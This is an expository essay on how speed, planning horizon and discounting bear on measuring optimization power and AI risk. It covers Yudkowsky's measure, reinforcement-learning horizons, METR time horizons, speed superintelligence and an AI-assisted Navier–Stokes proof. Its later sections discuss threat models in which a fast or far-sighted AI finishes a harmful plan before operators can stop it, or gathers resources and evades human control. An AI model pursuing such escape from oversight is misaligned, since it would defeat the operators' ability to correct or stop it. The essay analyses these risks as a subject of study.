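# Time in optimization: speed, planning horizon and discounting

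## Speed, planning horizon and discounting defined

An optimizer is a system that steers the world towards some outcomes and away from others. A chess program, for example, moves the game from most positions towards the few endings in which it wins. People and companies are optimizers too, and so, on many accounts, is natural selection. Theorists want to know how strong a given optimizer is, partly because a strong one with the wrong target could do great harm. The best-known measure of optimization includes neither how long the steering takes nor how long its results last, and researchers disagree about whether that is a defect. They also disagree about what would make an optimizer dangerous: its speed, how far ahead it plans, or its strength.

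### Optimization as hitting a small target

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed a measure that needs two ingredients. One is a preference ordering, which ranks outcomes from worst to best by the optimizer's own lights. The other is a way of counting outcomes. Take the outcome that the system achieved, count every outcome that ranks at least as high, and divide by the number of all possible outcomes. The result is the relative size of the target that the system hit. Such shares shrink very fast (someone shuffling the letters of a book would need far more than a trillion tries to produce a play as good as Shakespeare's), so Yudkowsky takes a logarithm:

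optimization power = −log₂ (outcomes at least as good as the one achieved ÷ all outcomes)

The score is measured in bits, and each extra bit halves the share of outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a later review of such formulas, gives an example in which a system achieves the second best of eight possible outcomes. Two of the eight, or a quarter, are at least that good, so the score is 2 bits. The best outcome would have scored 3 bits and the worst 0, since every outcome is at least as good as the worst.

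Plain counting treats all outcomes as equally likely, which they rarely are. The more general version replaces the count with a baseline, the assumed probability distribution over outcomes when the optimizer does not act. A score of 2 bits then means that an outcome at least this good had a one in four chance without the optimizer. One commenter on the review pointed out that a taco is easy to get in Berkeley and hard to get in a desert, so the baselines differ and the same taco gets very different scores in the two places. The commenter argued that finding the right baseline is most of the problem.

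The preference ordering matters as much. If someone flips a coin 30 times and declares afterwards that some mind wanted exactly that string, the string scores 30 bits. Yudkowsky answers that a supposed preference counts only if it helps predict what happens. He accepted that nobody can calculate the exact number for most real problems, and offered the measure as an ideal to compare rougher methods against.

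### What the score leaves out

Suppose two systems each bring about an outcome in the best 1/1024 of the possibilities, ranked only by the state of the world when each system finishes. Both score 10 bits, because 1024 is 2 to the tenth power. One took an hour to produce a result that lasts a day, and the other took a year to produce a result that lasts a century.

Both systems score 10 bits, but most people would want to know more about them than that, and might disagree about which is more powerful. Dividing the score by the time taken puts the fast system ahead by a factor of almost 9,000, while multiplying it by how long the result lasts puts the slow system ahead by a factor of more than 36,000. Anyone who wants a single number that reflects both speed and persistence must decide how much speed is worth how much persistence, and Yudkowsky's formula doesn't set that rate.

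Speed here means how soon a system brings the world into its target region, the set of outcomes it steers towards. It is measured in outside time, such as hours or days, rather than in computing steps. When to start measuring is less obvious. Yudkowsky noted that the programmers of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, had to optimize only once, while the machine had to optimize again in every game. Similarly, an hour's work by a trained system may rest on years of work by the people who built it.

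An early comment under Yudkowsky's post complained that the metric ignores how many trials a search takes and how many of them have to happen one after another. For example, a machine that draws outcomes at random needs on average 1,024 draws to land in the best 1/1024, which takes about 17 hours at one draw a minute. A bank of 1,024 such machines has a 63% chance of a hit within the first minute. A hit scores at least 10 bits in both cases. Another commenter, under the 2023 review, imagined two adjacent buttons, one that brings about the best possible world and one that produces a taco. The buttons are equally easy to press, but their scores are far apart because the measure depends on the state reached, not on how the system got there.

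Yudkowsky ended the post by defining intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", which makes the use of resources, presumably including time, part of the concept of intelligence but not of the concept of power. People disagree about whether this separation is enough.

### Rewards and discounting

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards, handles time more explicitly. Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of the field's standard textbook, describe an agent that interacts with an environment in steps. At each step the agent observes a state and chooses an action. One step later it receives a reward, which is a single number, and finds itself in a new state. The whole sequence of states, actions and rewards is a trajectory, and the agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy. The agent tries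 to maximize the expected value of a discounted sum of rewards, the return:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + γ³R₄ + …

The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number from 0 to 1. Each further step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by γ. At γ = 0 only the next reward counts, and Sutton and Barto call such an agent myopic. As γ approaches 1, the agent becomes more far-sighted. At γ = 1, the total reward can be infinite if the interaction never ends. This undiscounted total also has the weakness that it ignores whether rewards come early or late, as Hutter (2006) points out in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*. Yudkowsky's measure likewise does not distinguish between the hour and the year.

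One of the textbook's examples is an office robot that collects empty cans and can search, wait for someone to bring it a can, or go back to recharge. The following numbers are invented to show the effect of γ. A search on a full battery yields three cans and always leaves the battery low. Waiting yields one can and uses no charge, recharging yields nothing, and a search on a low battery ends in a rescue that loses the robot three points. With a low battery, a myopic robot always waits, because waiting yields a can immediately and recharging doesn't. Alternating between recharging and searching would yield an average of 1.5 cans a step, but the robot must first give up the can it would get by waiting. Comparing the discounted sums shows that recharging is the better choice when γ is above one half.

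There are several ways to turn γ into a distance. The half-life, ln 2 ÷ ln(1/γ), is the number of steps after which a reward's weight has fallen to one half. Half of the total weight lies within that distance and half beyond it. Another common figure is 1/(1−γ), the value of an endless stream of rewards of 1. With γ = 0.95, such a stream is worth as much as 20 undiscounted rewards. In *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, Leike (2016) defines the distance as the smallest number of steps that holds all but a chosen share of the total weight, called the tolerance. The last column below uses a tolerance of 1%.

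| Discount factor | Half-life (steps) | 1/(1−γ) (steps) | Steps that hold 99% of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | about 13.5 | 20 | 90 |
| 0.99 | about 69 | 100 | 459 |

All of these figures are versions of the effective horizon, the distance beyond which discounted rewards no longer noticeably affect choices. The cutoff is gradual. With γ = 0.95, a reward 20 steps further away still has 36% of its weight, and a large enough reward can matter from much further away. As a rule of thumb, Hutter says an agent with this γ will not plan more than about 10 to 20 steps ahead. The figures also assume a constant discount factor; other discount functions can give a horizon that lengthens as the agent ages.

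A step has no fixed length, so a discount factor can be converted into outside time only if the length of a step is stated. Sutton and Barto stress that steps can be arbitrary stages of decision-making, from setting the voltage of a motor to deciding whether to go to graduate school. With γ = 0.99, the half-life is under five seconds at 15 steps a second and more than two months at one step a day.

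### Five quantities that share a name

The planning horizon is the number of steps a system looks ahead when it chooses an action. Chess programs often search a fixed number of moves deep and then roughly estimate how good the resulting position is, a method Hutter describes as naive but workable.

A system's goal horizon is how far into the future its goals extend. In chess the goal lies at the end of the game, which may be 50 moves away when the program searches only ten moves ahead. The program therefore relies on a rough estimate of how good the positions are where its search stops. Reinforcement learning has a general form of this estimate, the value function, which estimates the total future reward from each state. In Sutton and Barto's golf example, the value of a position is minus the number of strokes still needed to reach the hole. A golfer who knew that number for every spot on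 the course could play perfectly while thinking only one stroke ahead. So a system with a short planning horizon can still pursue a distant goal. A long-lasting effect doesn't prove that whoever caused it planned far ahead or had a distant goal. Someone who tips solvent down a well can spoil it for decades while thinking only about that afternoon.

The effective horizon is a property of the objective, whereas the planning horizon is a property of the procedure that picks the action. Authors often merge them. *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lefebvre and Durand, 2025), for instance, treats the choice of discount factor as the choice of the agent's planning horizon. The two can differ widely. An agent with γ = 0.99 may search only three steps deep. If an agent with γ = 0.5 can simulate a thousand steps, most of them are of little use to it, since a reward's weight falls below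 a thousandth after ten steps.

An episode is the stretch of time over which training rewards or penalises a system's behaviour, such as one game or one run through a maze. When it ends, the environment resets, and the next episode begins independently of how the last one went. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers on AI agents built from language models, warn against confusing an episode with a session, the continuous period in which a user interacts with an agent; one episode can run across several sessions. They also use "horizon" for the number of sequential decisions a task requires, which they distinguish from the amount of text a model can attend to at once and from memory that persists between steps or sessions. Episode length limits which consequences can affect the training reward. Whether it also limits what the trained system aims at is contested.

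The task time horizon, published by the AI evaluation organisation METR, is the figure that appears most often in the news. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which an AI agent should succeed half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that recent results have risen quickly. The horizon measures the difficulty of a task, so completing a thousand separate one-hour problems still counts as a horizon of one hour. In a note on common misreadings, METR (2026) rejected the idea that the figure is the time an AI can work on its own. AI agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The difficulty scale is also uneven, because Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation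 and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

An imaginary coding agent can have a different value for each of these. It looks three steps ahead. Its developer trained it on episodes of 200 steps with γ = 0.99, which gives a half-life of 69 steps. It succeeds at half of the tasks that take a skilled programmer eight hours, and takes one hour on each. Its goal might be to pass the tests at the end of the current job, or it might concern the state of the code a year from now, and you can't tell which from the other numbers.

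### The two disputes

The dispute about measurement is about whose preferences the score should reflect. An ordering of outcomes can already rank "finished today" above "finished next year", and a century of some good above a day of it. Defenders of the outcome measure can say that the score already includes time if the optimizer has such preferences, and that time is otherwise irrelevant to how well the optimizer did. Their critics want a measure that is useful to bystanders, who have reason to care whether the optimizer needs an hour or a year even if the optimizer is indifferent.

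People disagree about which property is most worrying. Some put speed first, because people cannot correct a system that acts faster than they can respond. Others fear a long planning horizon, because gathering resources and evading control may help a system carry out plans that span years. A third group expects strength in short tasks to matter more than long-range planning. A series of short-sighted steps, each chosen for its immediate payoff, could also lead to a distant outcome that no planner considered.

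## The view that a measure of outcomes is enough

Defenders of the outcome measure can argue that a separate dimension for time would count time twice, since the optimizer's preferences already cover it.

### Arrival times and histories as outcomes

In one of Yudkowsky's examples, a friend drives him to the airport in a city Yudkowsky doesn't know. He can't predict any of the turns, but he can predict where the drive will end. A natural baseline is a driver who turns at random. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a random driver has a 1/8 chance of reaching the airport that day, a 1/64 chance of reaching it within an hour and a 1/1024 chance of reaching it within half an hour. If the ordering of outcomes only separates arriving from not arriving, the friend scores 3 bits however long the drive takes. If the ordering also ranks earlier arrivals higher, the same formula accounts for speed,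 giving 6 bits for an hour's drive and 10 bits for half an hour's.

A measure of outcomes can also count duration if each outcome is a whole history. Formal measures over trajectories take this idea further. Suppose a lake, left alone, is clean or dirty each day with equal probability, regardless of its state the day before. Keeping it clean for one day scores 1 bit, and keeping it clean for ten days scores 10. If the ordering ranks ten-day histories by their number of clean days, nine clean days score about 6.5 bits, because 11 of the 1,024 possible histories are at least that good.

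An outcome doesn't score higher just because it lasts longer, though. If the lake stays as it was on the first day, ten clean days are as likely as one and score only 1 bit. Defenders would call that correct, since the other nine days needed no steering. But the score doesn't measure how long a harm will last.

Considering whole histories also explains behaviour that looks inconsistent from moment to moment. Yudkowsky (2008) wrote in *Optimization* that a system cycling through preferences (A over B, B over C, C over A) is not optimizing, unless it values the stages of the cycle for their own sake. A commenter gave the example of a prisoner whose jailer offers a choice of food, water or a good book every few hours. The prisoner doesn't pick the same thing each time. This isn't irrational, because a day with all three is better than a day with only food.

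The drawback of this flexibility is that any behaviour is optimal under an ordering that ranks the resulting history first. Another commenter on the post raised a similar worry about preferences in general. Yudkowsky's rule that a supposed preference must help to predict events excludes orderings that someone makes up afterwards. A third commenter added that the things people usefully call optimizers have preferences that stay stable for longer than the observations take. So time matters a little even on this view, because preferences must stay stable long enough for an observer to test a prediction.

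### Bounded rewards in place of a discount factor

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter faced the same problem when they set out to measure intelligence, which they define as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They represent goals as rewards between 0 and 1 in each cycle of interaction. *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2006) compares two agents in an environment that gives a reward of 1 for one action and 0 for the other. One agent always acts at random. The other gets no reward for 100 cycles, gets the full reward in each cycle until cycle 5,000, and then acts at random. The random agent does better in the short term, the other does better in the medium term, and they do equally well in the limit. Which agent is better depends on the judge's temporal preferences, and Legg and Hutter wanted those to be "included in the model, not external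 to it".

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) describes a second pair of agents that makes the trade-off easier to calculate. A steady agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every cycle. An exploring agent averages 0.2 for 80 cycles and then earns 1.0 in every cycle after that. After 100 cycles the steady agent leads by 90 to 36. The explorer draws level at cycle 640, and by cycle 1,000 it leads by 936 to 900. If rewards are discounted, the choice of discount factor γ determines which agent scores higher. The explorer comes out ahead only if γ is above about 0.998, an effective horizon of roughly 600 cycles.

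Legg and Hutter reject every fixed horizon because some task will always need a longer one. Looking five moves ahead is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess. They also wanted a single definition of intelligence, and a free parameter would have given them many.

Legg and Hutter consider the near-harmonic discount, which has no fixed horizon and gives the reward in cycle i a weight of 1/i². At any cycle k, the rewards still to come have a total weight of about 1/k, and about half of that weight falls within the next k cycles, a span equal to the agent's age. Legg and Hutter find this appealing because people of age k seldom plan more than k years ahead, and because it doesn't require choosing a global time scale.

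They nevertheless prefer to drop discounting altogether. Discounting keeps the total reward finite and sets the relative weight of early and late rewards. It isn't needed for either purpose if the measure admits only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. The value of an agent is then the expected sum of its rewards, with temporal preference "already factored in" by the environment. Suppose one environment gives a hundredth of the rewards above for 100 cycles and then stops, while another gives a thousandth of them for 1,000 cycles. With no discount factor, the steady agent scores higher than the exploring agent in the first environment, 0.90 to 0.36, and lower in the second, 0.900 to 0.936.

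Legg and Hutter argue that the bound on total reward need not be a limit on the universe itself, because reward for a particular agent is an interpretation of the state of the world. In their view, the most accurate model would have a separate goal system that makes this interpretation and respects the bound. This is close to the outcome view, since it makes time a matter of goals. However, the bound excludes some goals, such as valuing every future year equally without end.

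Legg and Hutter combine an agent's results across all the environments they admit and give simpler environments more weight, so this weighting now determines how much quick success counts relative to slow success. They also measure time in cycles, in which the agent and the environment take turns, rather than in seconds. The agent may be any rule for choosing actions, even one that no computer could carry out. An agent that thinks for a year before each move therefore gets the same score as one that makes the same moves after a second's thought.

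### Optimizers without a trajectory

Some optimizers don't appear to have a trajectory, which is a problem for definitions of optimization that involve time. The AI safety researcher Alex Flint (2020) nevertheless gives such a definition in *The ground of optimization*. Flint's "optimizing system" tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, the basin of attraction, even if something disturbs it on the way. One example is a program that computes the square root of two by starting with a guess of 1 and repeatedly reducing the error. If someone changes the running estimate to 3, the program may need a different number of steps, but it ends at the same answer. A building crew also qualifies if it replaces walls that someone removed overnight. A table of moving billiard balls doesn't, because a nudge to one ball changes where they come to rest. Flint's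 definition depends on whether the system would still have reached its target after a disturbance, unlike Yudkowsky's measure, which depends on how improbable the final state is.

A commenter's biggest objection was that this definition "inherently requires time", since it needs a state before and a state after. The usual statement of an optimization problem, to find the x that makes f(x) largest or smallest, doesn't mention time. The commenter's counterexample was a program that differentiates a convex function symbolically and solves for the point where the slope is zero, without making a series of improving guesses. Given x² − 6x + 10, it would derive 2x − 6 and return x = 3.

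Flint replied that such one-shot methods are rare in practice, because numerical instability leads people to use iterative ones even for systems of linear equations. That is overstated, since Gaussian elimination, a one-shot method, is a standard way to solve linear systems. Flint's better point is that an error from a flipped bit grows during Gaussian elimination, while an iterative method corrects it. Flint conceded that one-shot solvers count as optimization in the ordinary sense and that "optimizing system" may not be quite the right term. Flint was interested in processes that keep driving the world towards a target despite disturbances.

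Another commenter argued that the one-shot solver fits the definition because the memory that will hold its answer could start with any contents and ends with the right ones, which provides a basin and a target. The objector answered that this is true of every deterministic program that prints output, and that a definition ought to explain why the solver is more of an optimizer than a random program. Yudkowsky's measure can do that if the baseline is a random answer, and it gives one-shot and iterative solvers the same score for the same result.

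The counterexample shows that optimization doesn't have to consist of gradual improvement. It doesn't show that speed is irrelevant, because a one-shot solver still takes time to run on a real computer. Flint's definition doesn't measure speed either, so a crew that takes ten years to build a house can qualify as readily as one that takes a month. Flint grades systems by how much disturbance they withstand, how cleanly they divide into an optimizer and a thing optimized, and how small a change would redirect them to another target. Flint adds a time limit ("up to time T") only as an optional refinement, because every real system eventually runs down.

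### Exhaustive search and the cost of resources

Exhaustive search tries every option and keeps the best. A commenter under *Optimization* pointed out that it is usually the best algorithm if nobody counts the evaluations, time or other resources it uses. With about a trillion options (2 to the 40th power) in no particular order, a computer that checks a million a second needs almost 13 days to find the best one by exhaustive search. If another program exploits the structure of the problem and finds the same option in a second, a measure of outcomes gives both searches the same score, 40 bits.

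The argument resumed in the comments under *How to measure optimisation power* (2012). A defender of Yudkowsky's measure replied that time already affects the outcome achieved. If someone is going to smash an AI in a year unless it produces something, a search that takes longer than that gains it nothing. The critic objected that exhaustive search would then score differently when run for ten minutes than for ten years. In the example above, exhaustive search can check 600 million options in ten minutes, and the best of them would typically score about 30 bits. The defender saw no problem with this, because the measure applies to a whole system, including its hardware and power supply, rather than to an abstract algorithm. The critic largely conceded. The defender's answer holds up, but it requires a deadline, which the person measuring has to set if nothing in the world imposes one.

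Yudkowsky left effort out of his measure because he thought difficulty depends on who is searching. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* had noted that climbing a single hill gets the same score as finding the highest of many peaks if the two landscapes are the same size. Yudkowsky replied that one mind may solve a problem with a short program when another mind may be unable to solve it. He also argued, in *Optimization*, that power is what matters when an AI could harm or benefit humanity on a global scale, because if an AI kills everyone, it makes no difference to the victims whether its methods were mechanical or "really intelligent".

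Yudkowsky would measure intelligence by dividing optimization power by the resources used. Evolution is stupid by that standard, because human engineers use vastly less time and material. Other researchers include time in the definition of intelligence. Yudkowsky's *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008) quotes Kurzweil, who lists time among the limited resources that intelligence uses well, and Lenat and Feigenbaum, who require intelligence to find an adequate solution rapidly.

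Dividing bits by time gives absurd results if taken literally. A single random guess scores about 1.4 bits on average, so at a million guesses a second, one guess earns more than a million bits a second. Searching for a full second yields about 21 bits, and the complete 13-day search averages less than a ten-thousandth of a bit a second. By this measure, the most intelligent policy is to guess once and stop. One commenter noticed a similar problem with bacteria, which might rate as smarter than humans because they accomplish far less but use far fewer resources. The economist Robin Hanson suggested treating a system's output as a function of all its inputs and asking how much each extra unit of input adds. Yudkowsky replied that this leaves open how to measure the output when it is, say, a scientific hypothesis or an economic rescue plan.

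### Who sets the price of delay

Comparing systems on the same time budget avoids the absurdity, but someone must choose the budget. If the ordering of outcomes includes time instead, someone must choose how much delay counts. Suppose two systems plan repairs to a flood barrier. The quick one delivers a plan of quality 6 out of 10 on day 1, and the slow one delivers a plan of quality 9 on day 10. In the baseline, every combination of a quality from 1 to 10 and a delivery day from 1 to 10 is equally likely. An analyst who expects a dry season subtracts 0.1 quality points for each day up to delivery, and another who expects storms subtracts 0.5. Both then apply Yudkowsky's formula correctly.

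| Points subtracted per day | Quick system | Slow system |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.29 bits | 2.32 bits |
| 0.5 | 2.00 bits | 1.32 bits |

The analysts agree about what each system did and about the baseline, but disagree about which system is the stronger optimizer. The ranking changes when the penalty per day passes a third of a point, and the formula provides no basis for setting the penalty above or below that value.

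A defender can reply that the optimizer's own preferences should set the penalty for delay. If the planning system regularly gives up quality to finish sooner, analysts can infer the penalty from its behaviour instead of choosing it themselves. This is a good answer wherever someone can observe such trade-offs, but it helps the people behind the barrier less. If the system is indifferent to delay, a plan of quality 6 scores 1 bit whether it is finished on day 1 or day 10, even with a storm due on day 5.

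## The view that speed is the decisive advantage

A plan that arrives after the storm is useless to the people behind the barrier, however good it is. Theorists who put speed first apply the same reasoning to conflicts between machines and people. In their view, a machine that finishes before anyone can respond needs only a plan that works, even if better plans exist.

### Minds that run thousands of times faster

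The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "speed superintelligence" for a system that can do whatever a human mind can do, but much faster. The simplest case, in a passage of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) that Milan (2024) reproduces in *On the potential of superfast minds*, is a whole brain emulation, a computer model that copies a brain closely enough to think as it does. At 10,000 times human speed, an emulation could read a book in a few seconds and write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. Bostrom imagines a friend dropping a teacup, which the fast mind would watch falling for several hours. (That is a little generous. A fall of one metre takes just under half a second, or about an hour and a quarter to a mind running at 10,000 times normal speed.)

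Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue for the figure of 10,000 in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to their book on the dangers of superintelligence. Transistors switch billions of times a second, while the fastest neurons fire about a hundred times. If reproducing one firing took a thousand transistor operations in sequence, a billion operations a second would still allow a million firings a second, 10,000 times the neuron's rate. They offer this as an illustration of what physics permits, not as a forecast. The calculation omits the computation that determines whether a neuron fires, which they doubt would need well over a thousand further operations in sequence. Another thousand would halve the advantage to 5,000.

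A machine that thinks much faster than humans would have two advantages. It could act before others respond, and it could think for longer about each choice. Suppose a harmful plan takes ten hours of work at human speed, and the operators need an hour to notice it and switch the machine off. They would have nine hours to spare if the machine worked at human speed, but at 10,000 times that speed it would finish in 3.6 seconds, before they could stop it.

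Defenders can do some of their thinking before the attack, though. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to Bostrom's chapter on the subject, notes that large organisations think slowly but can still react quickly if they have prepared. A shop assistant can stop a thief at once because the company worked out its procedures months or years earlier. An automatic cut-off could protect people from a fast machine in the same way, provided somebody foresaw what the machine would try.

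### Fixed targets and fixed budgets

A claim that one system is 10,000 times faster than another is incomplete until someone states what both have to achieve. *Benchmarking in Optimization* (2020), a guide to good practice, lists two questions that researchers usually ask when they compare optimization algorithms: how fast an algorithm reaches a given quality (fixed-target measurement), and what quality it reaches within a given budget (fixed-budget measurement). On a graph of quality against time, a fixed target is a horizontal line and a fixed budget is a vertical one. How soon a system reaches its target region is a fixed-target measure of speed.

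The table below gives invented scores, out of 100, for the best solution each of two algorithms has found by each deadline. In this example, each algorithm first reaches its score at the time stated.

| Deadline | Algorithm A | Algorithm B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 60 | 20 |
| 20 minutes | 75 | 60 |
| 1 hour | 80 | 85 |
| 10 hours | 82 | 98 |

Algorithm A is ahead of B at 20 minutes and behind at an hour. With a target of 60, A is 20 times faster. With a target of 85, B takes an hour and A doesn't get there in ten hours. Which algorithm is faster therefore depends on the time limit or the target. Such reversals also happen with real algorithms. *Fixed-Target Runtime Analysis* (2020) reports that artificial immune systems, search methods modelled on the body's defences, typically take longer than evolutionary algorithms to find the optimum. However, theorists have proved that they can do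 better with relatively small budgets.

Hansen, Auger and colleagues (2016), in *COCO*, a description of a widely used benchmarking platform, argue for measuring how long an algorithm takes to reach a fixed target. If algorithm A reaches the target in a seventh of the time B takes, it is seven times faster, but if A's remaining error after a fixed budget is half of B's, there is no general way to tell how much harder that was to achieve. Because some runs never reach the target, Hansen and colleagues imagine restarting the algorithm after each failure, and they add the evaluations used in the failed runs to those used in the successful one. An algorithm that succeeds in one attempt out of four, at 100 evaluations an attempt, therefore needs 400 evaluations on average.

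Hansen and colleagues count evaluations (the number of candidate solutions the algorithm tries) instead of seconds, because seconds depend on the machine and the programmer. This makes sense for comparing algorithms, but it would show no advantage for Bostrom's emulation, which takes the same mental steps as the original brain, only faster. Anyone asking whether people can respond in time has to convert the count back into clock time.

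AI evaluators face the same choice. METR (2026) says agents are usually scored at a fixed expenditure, and warns that this becomes less useful when scores keep rising at high spending. If the curve is still rising when a test stops, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) treats the score as only a lower bound on what the model can do. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) similarly criticizes tests that use a single tight budget. In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown proposes publishing the whole curve of performance against computation. Benchmarkers of ordinary algorithms already do this when they want to avoid choosing a deadline.

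### Turning thinking time into better choices

A fast system can finish early or use the spare time to search further. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how much extra search improves play in Hex, a game in which two players place tokens on a board and the first to connect their own two sides wins. Jones used AlphaZero, an algorithm that trains a neural network through games against itself and improves the network's choice of moves with a tree search, which examines possible continuations. Jones trained about 200 networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, then had trained networks play on the largest board with search trees of 1 to 512 positions. Larger trees made the same network substantially stronger, although the gains eventually levelled off.

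Search could also replace training. For players of equal strength, each tenfold increase in training computation cut the computation needed during play by a factor of about fifteen, until the search had shrunk to a single position. This rate surprised Jones, who had expected computation during play to achieve much less than the same amount of computation during training. Jones suggests that search does better than expected because it deals only with the position on the board, while training has to prepare the network for every position that might arise.

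Another of Jones's results suggests a limit to the advantage of speed. In Hex, the training computation needed for perfect play rose sevenfold with each increase in board size, for example from 8×8 to 9×9. If that trend continued, a learner 10,000 times faster than another could master a board less than five sizes larger in the same outside time. Hex is only one game, but wherever the computation needed grows exponentially with the size of the problem, even a much faster system can solve only modestly larger problems.

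Reasoning models, which are language models that write out intermediate steps before answering, can similarly trade time for quality. They can use extra computation in sequence, on one longer line of reasoning, or in parallel, on several separate attempts. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) compared the two on tasks that require a long series of correct steps. At each turn, a model without written-out reasoning produced many short answers and took a majority vote, using about as many tokens (fragments of words) as the reasoning version of the model. Voting, which can't correct a step that most attempts get wrong, helped only slightly, while sequential reasoning gave substantial gains.

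Extra time improves a system's choices only if the system has a good way to use it. In *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025), models solving ordinary mathematics problems with 16,000 tokens were about 22% more accurate when they divided the tokens among parallel attempts than when prompts told them to wait and think more. Extending one line of reasoning sometimes lowered accuracy. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) tested for the same decline both when researchers made models reason for longer and when the models did so unprompted.

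Those who put speed first can answer that a fast mind can use both methods. As *Superintelligence 5* points out, a single fast system can try varied approaches one after another, which gives it most of the benefit of a group. A group can't imitate a fast individual in the same way if each step depends on the one before. For example, if a job takes 100 hours at normal speed and 10 of those hours are steps that must be done in order, one worker at ten times normal speed finishes in 10 hours. Ten thousand workers at normal speed need slightly longer, even if they divide the other 90 hours perfectly.

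### The 88-hour proof

In September 2026, OpenAI settled the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem within days. The problem asks whether, under the equations that describe how fluids move, a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 2026) dates the start of the work to 1 September, when the company heard rumours that other people had solved two Millennium problems. About 88 hours after OpenAI launched the first AI agents, a group of around 10,000 agents had proved that the flow can break down under a smooth outside force. Another model took 17 more hours to put the proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step.

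The rumour was about Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. According to a blog post about the proof by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), they had been working on related problems for almost a year and had a breakthrough on 15 August. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that by 22 August they had a computer-checked proof for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. They were planning a more elegant write-up when they learned that word had reached OpenAI, so they published in a hurry. Buckmaster apologised for one of the three papers, calling it "AI slop". A slower rival can lose its lead just because others hear about it. Willison compares the episode to computer security, where a rumour of a bug may now be enough for someone to set agents looking for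 it.

The work took so little calendar time mostly because the agents ran in parallel. Ten thousand agents running for 88 hours amount to about 100 years of agent time. OpenAI reports using 130 billion tokens on the problem, which is roughly 41 tokens a second for each agent if all of them ran throughout, or about 12 times as fast as a person speaks. The true rate was probably higher, because OpenAI moved agents over from other problems partway through, but even three times that rate would be far below Bostrom's 10,000-fold speedup. Words per second are also only a crude measure of thinking speed.

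Some of the work still had to happen in sequence. Nearly 100 agents first spent about 50 hours on a version of the Euler problem, and OpenAI then gave their solution to the agents working on Navier–Stokes. Later it collected the most useful ideas from each group and passed them to the others. OpenAI hasn't published a run with fewer or slower agents, so nobody can say how much longer the proof would have taken without either advantage.

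OpenAI's 88 hours and its rivals' year don't show that OpenAI was about 100 times faster, because the two teams proved different theorems and both started from the work of others. Quanta Magazine traces the central method to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who combined an infinite sequence of well-behaved flows into one that breaks down. They had not managed to keep the outside force smooth. That step was left for the AI systems, so the 88 hours cover only the last stage of a project that took mathematicians years. Buckmaster has suggested that OpenAI may also have benefited from work that he and Alpöge did with its products. OpenAI denies seeing that work, though it can't rule out that anonymised data from their use helped to improve its models.

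### Speed without reach

Critics object that a fast system without resources or influence over the outside world only finishes small things sooner. Bostrom's fast mind can order a new teacup before a dropped one hits the floor, but the delivery takes just as long. Speed also doesn't supply missing ability. A chimpanzee's mind running 10,000 times faster would probably still not discover calculus. Bostrom treats quality superintelligence, the ability to do intellectual work that humans can't do at all, as separate from speed superintelligence.

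A commenter under *Superintelligence 5* doubted that extra thinking produces much, even for capable minds. By the commenter's count, significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 from 1800 to 2000. The commenter blamed poor organisation, saying that scientists can't read or use most of their colleagues' work. Others replied that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. A single fast mind would avoid much of the difficulty of sharing results among thousands of people, but it would find the remaining discoveries just as hard to make as everyone else does.

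Bostrom answers the objection about reach by distinguishing direct from indirect reach. A fast system, a large collective and a system of higher quality differ in direct reach, because each is good at different tasks. But each could eventually create the others, so their indirect reach is the same. A fast mind that lacks money, tools or a better design could use its extra time to get them. Yudkowsky and Soares add in *How smart could a superintelligence get?* that superiority in only one or two respects may be enough for a decisive advantage, because small advantages compound. They cite the Spanish conquistadors, who overcame other societies without having different brains.

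The conquistadors are weak evidence for speed, because they relied on weapons, local allies and epidemics rather than faster thinking. The argument from indirect reach is better, but "eventually" leaves out how long the conversion takes. If the harmful plan from the earlier example also needs a part that takes two days to arrive, a 10,000-fold speedup shortens the plan from 58 hours to 48, and operators who need one hour still have plenty of time. Waiting for experiments and the physical limits on computing cause similar delays. A system that already has money, computing power and access to networks has less to wait for. OpenAI's agents had all the resources their task required, including computing that an OpenAI researcher priced at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine. They could also finish a proof without moving anything in the physical world.

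## The view that a long planning horizon makes an optimizer dangerous

A system that lacks money, tools or computing power has reason to acquire them only if it gives enough weight to what happens afterwards. The theorists who worry most about long planning horizons therefore argue that an optimizer becomes dangerous when distant consequences affect its choices, because gathering resources and escaping human control have drawbacks now and benefits later. The computer scientist Michael Cohen and several co-authors have proposed a ban on the most capable systems of this kind.

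### Power as an investment

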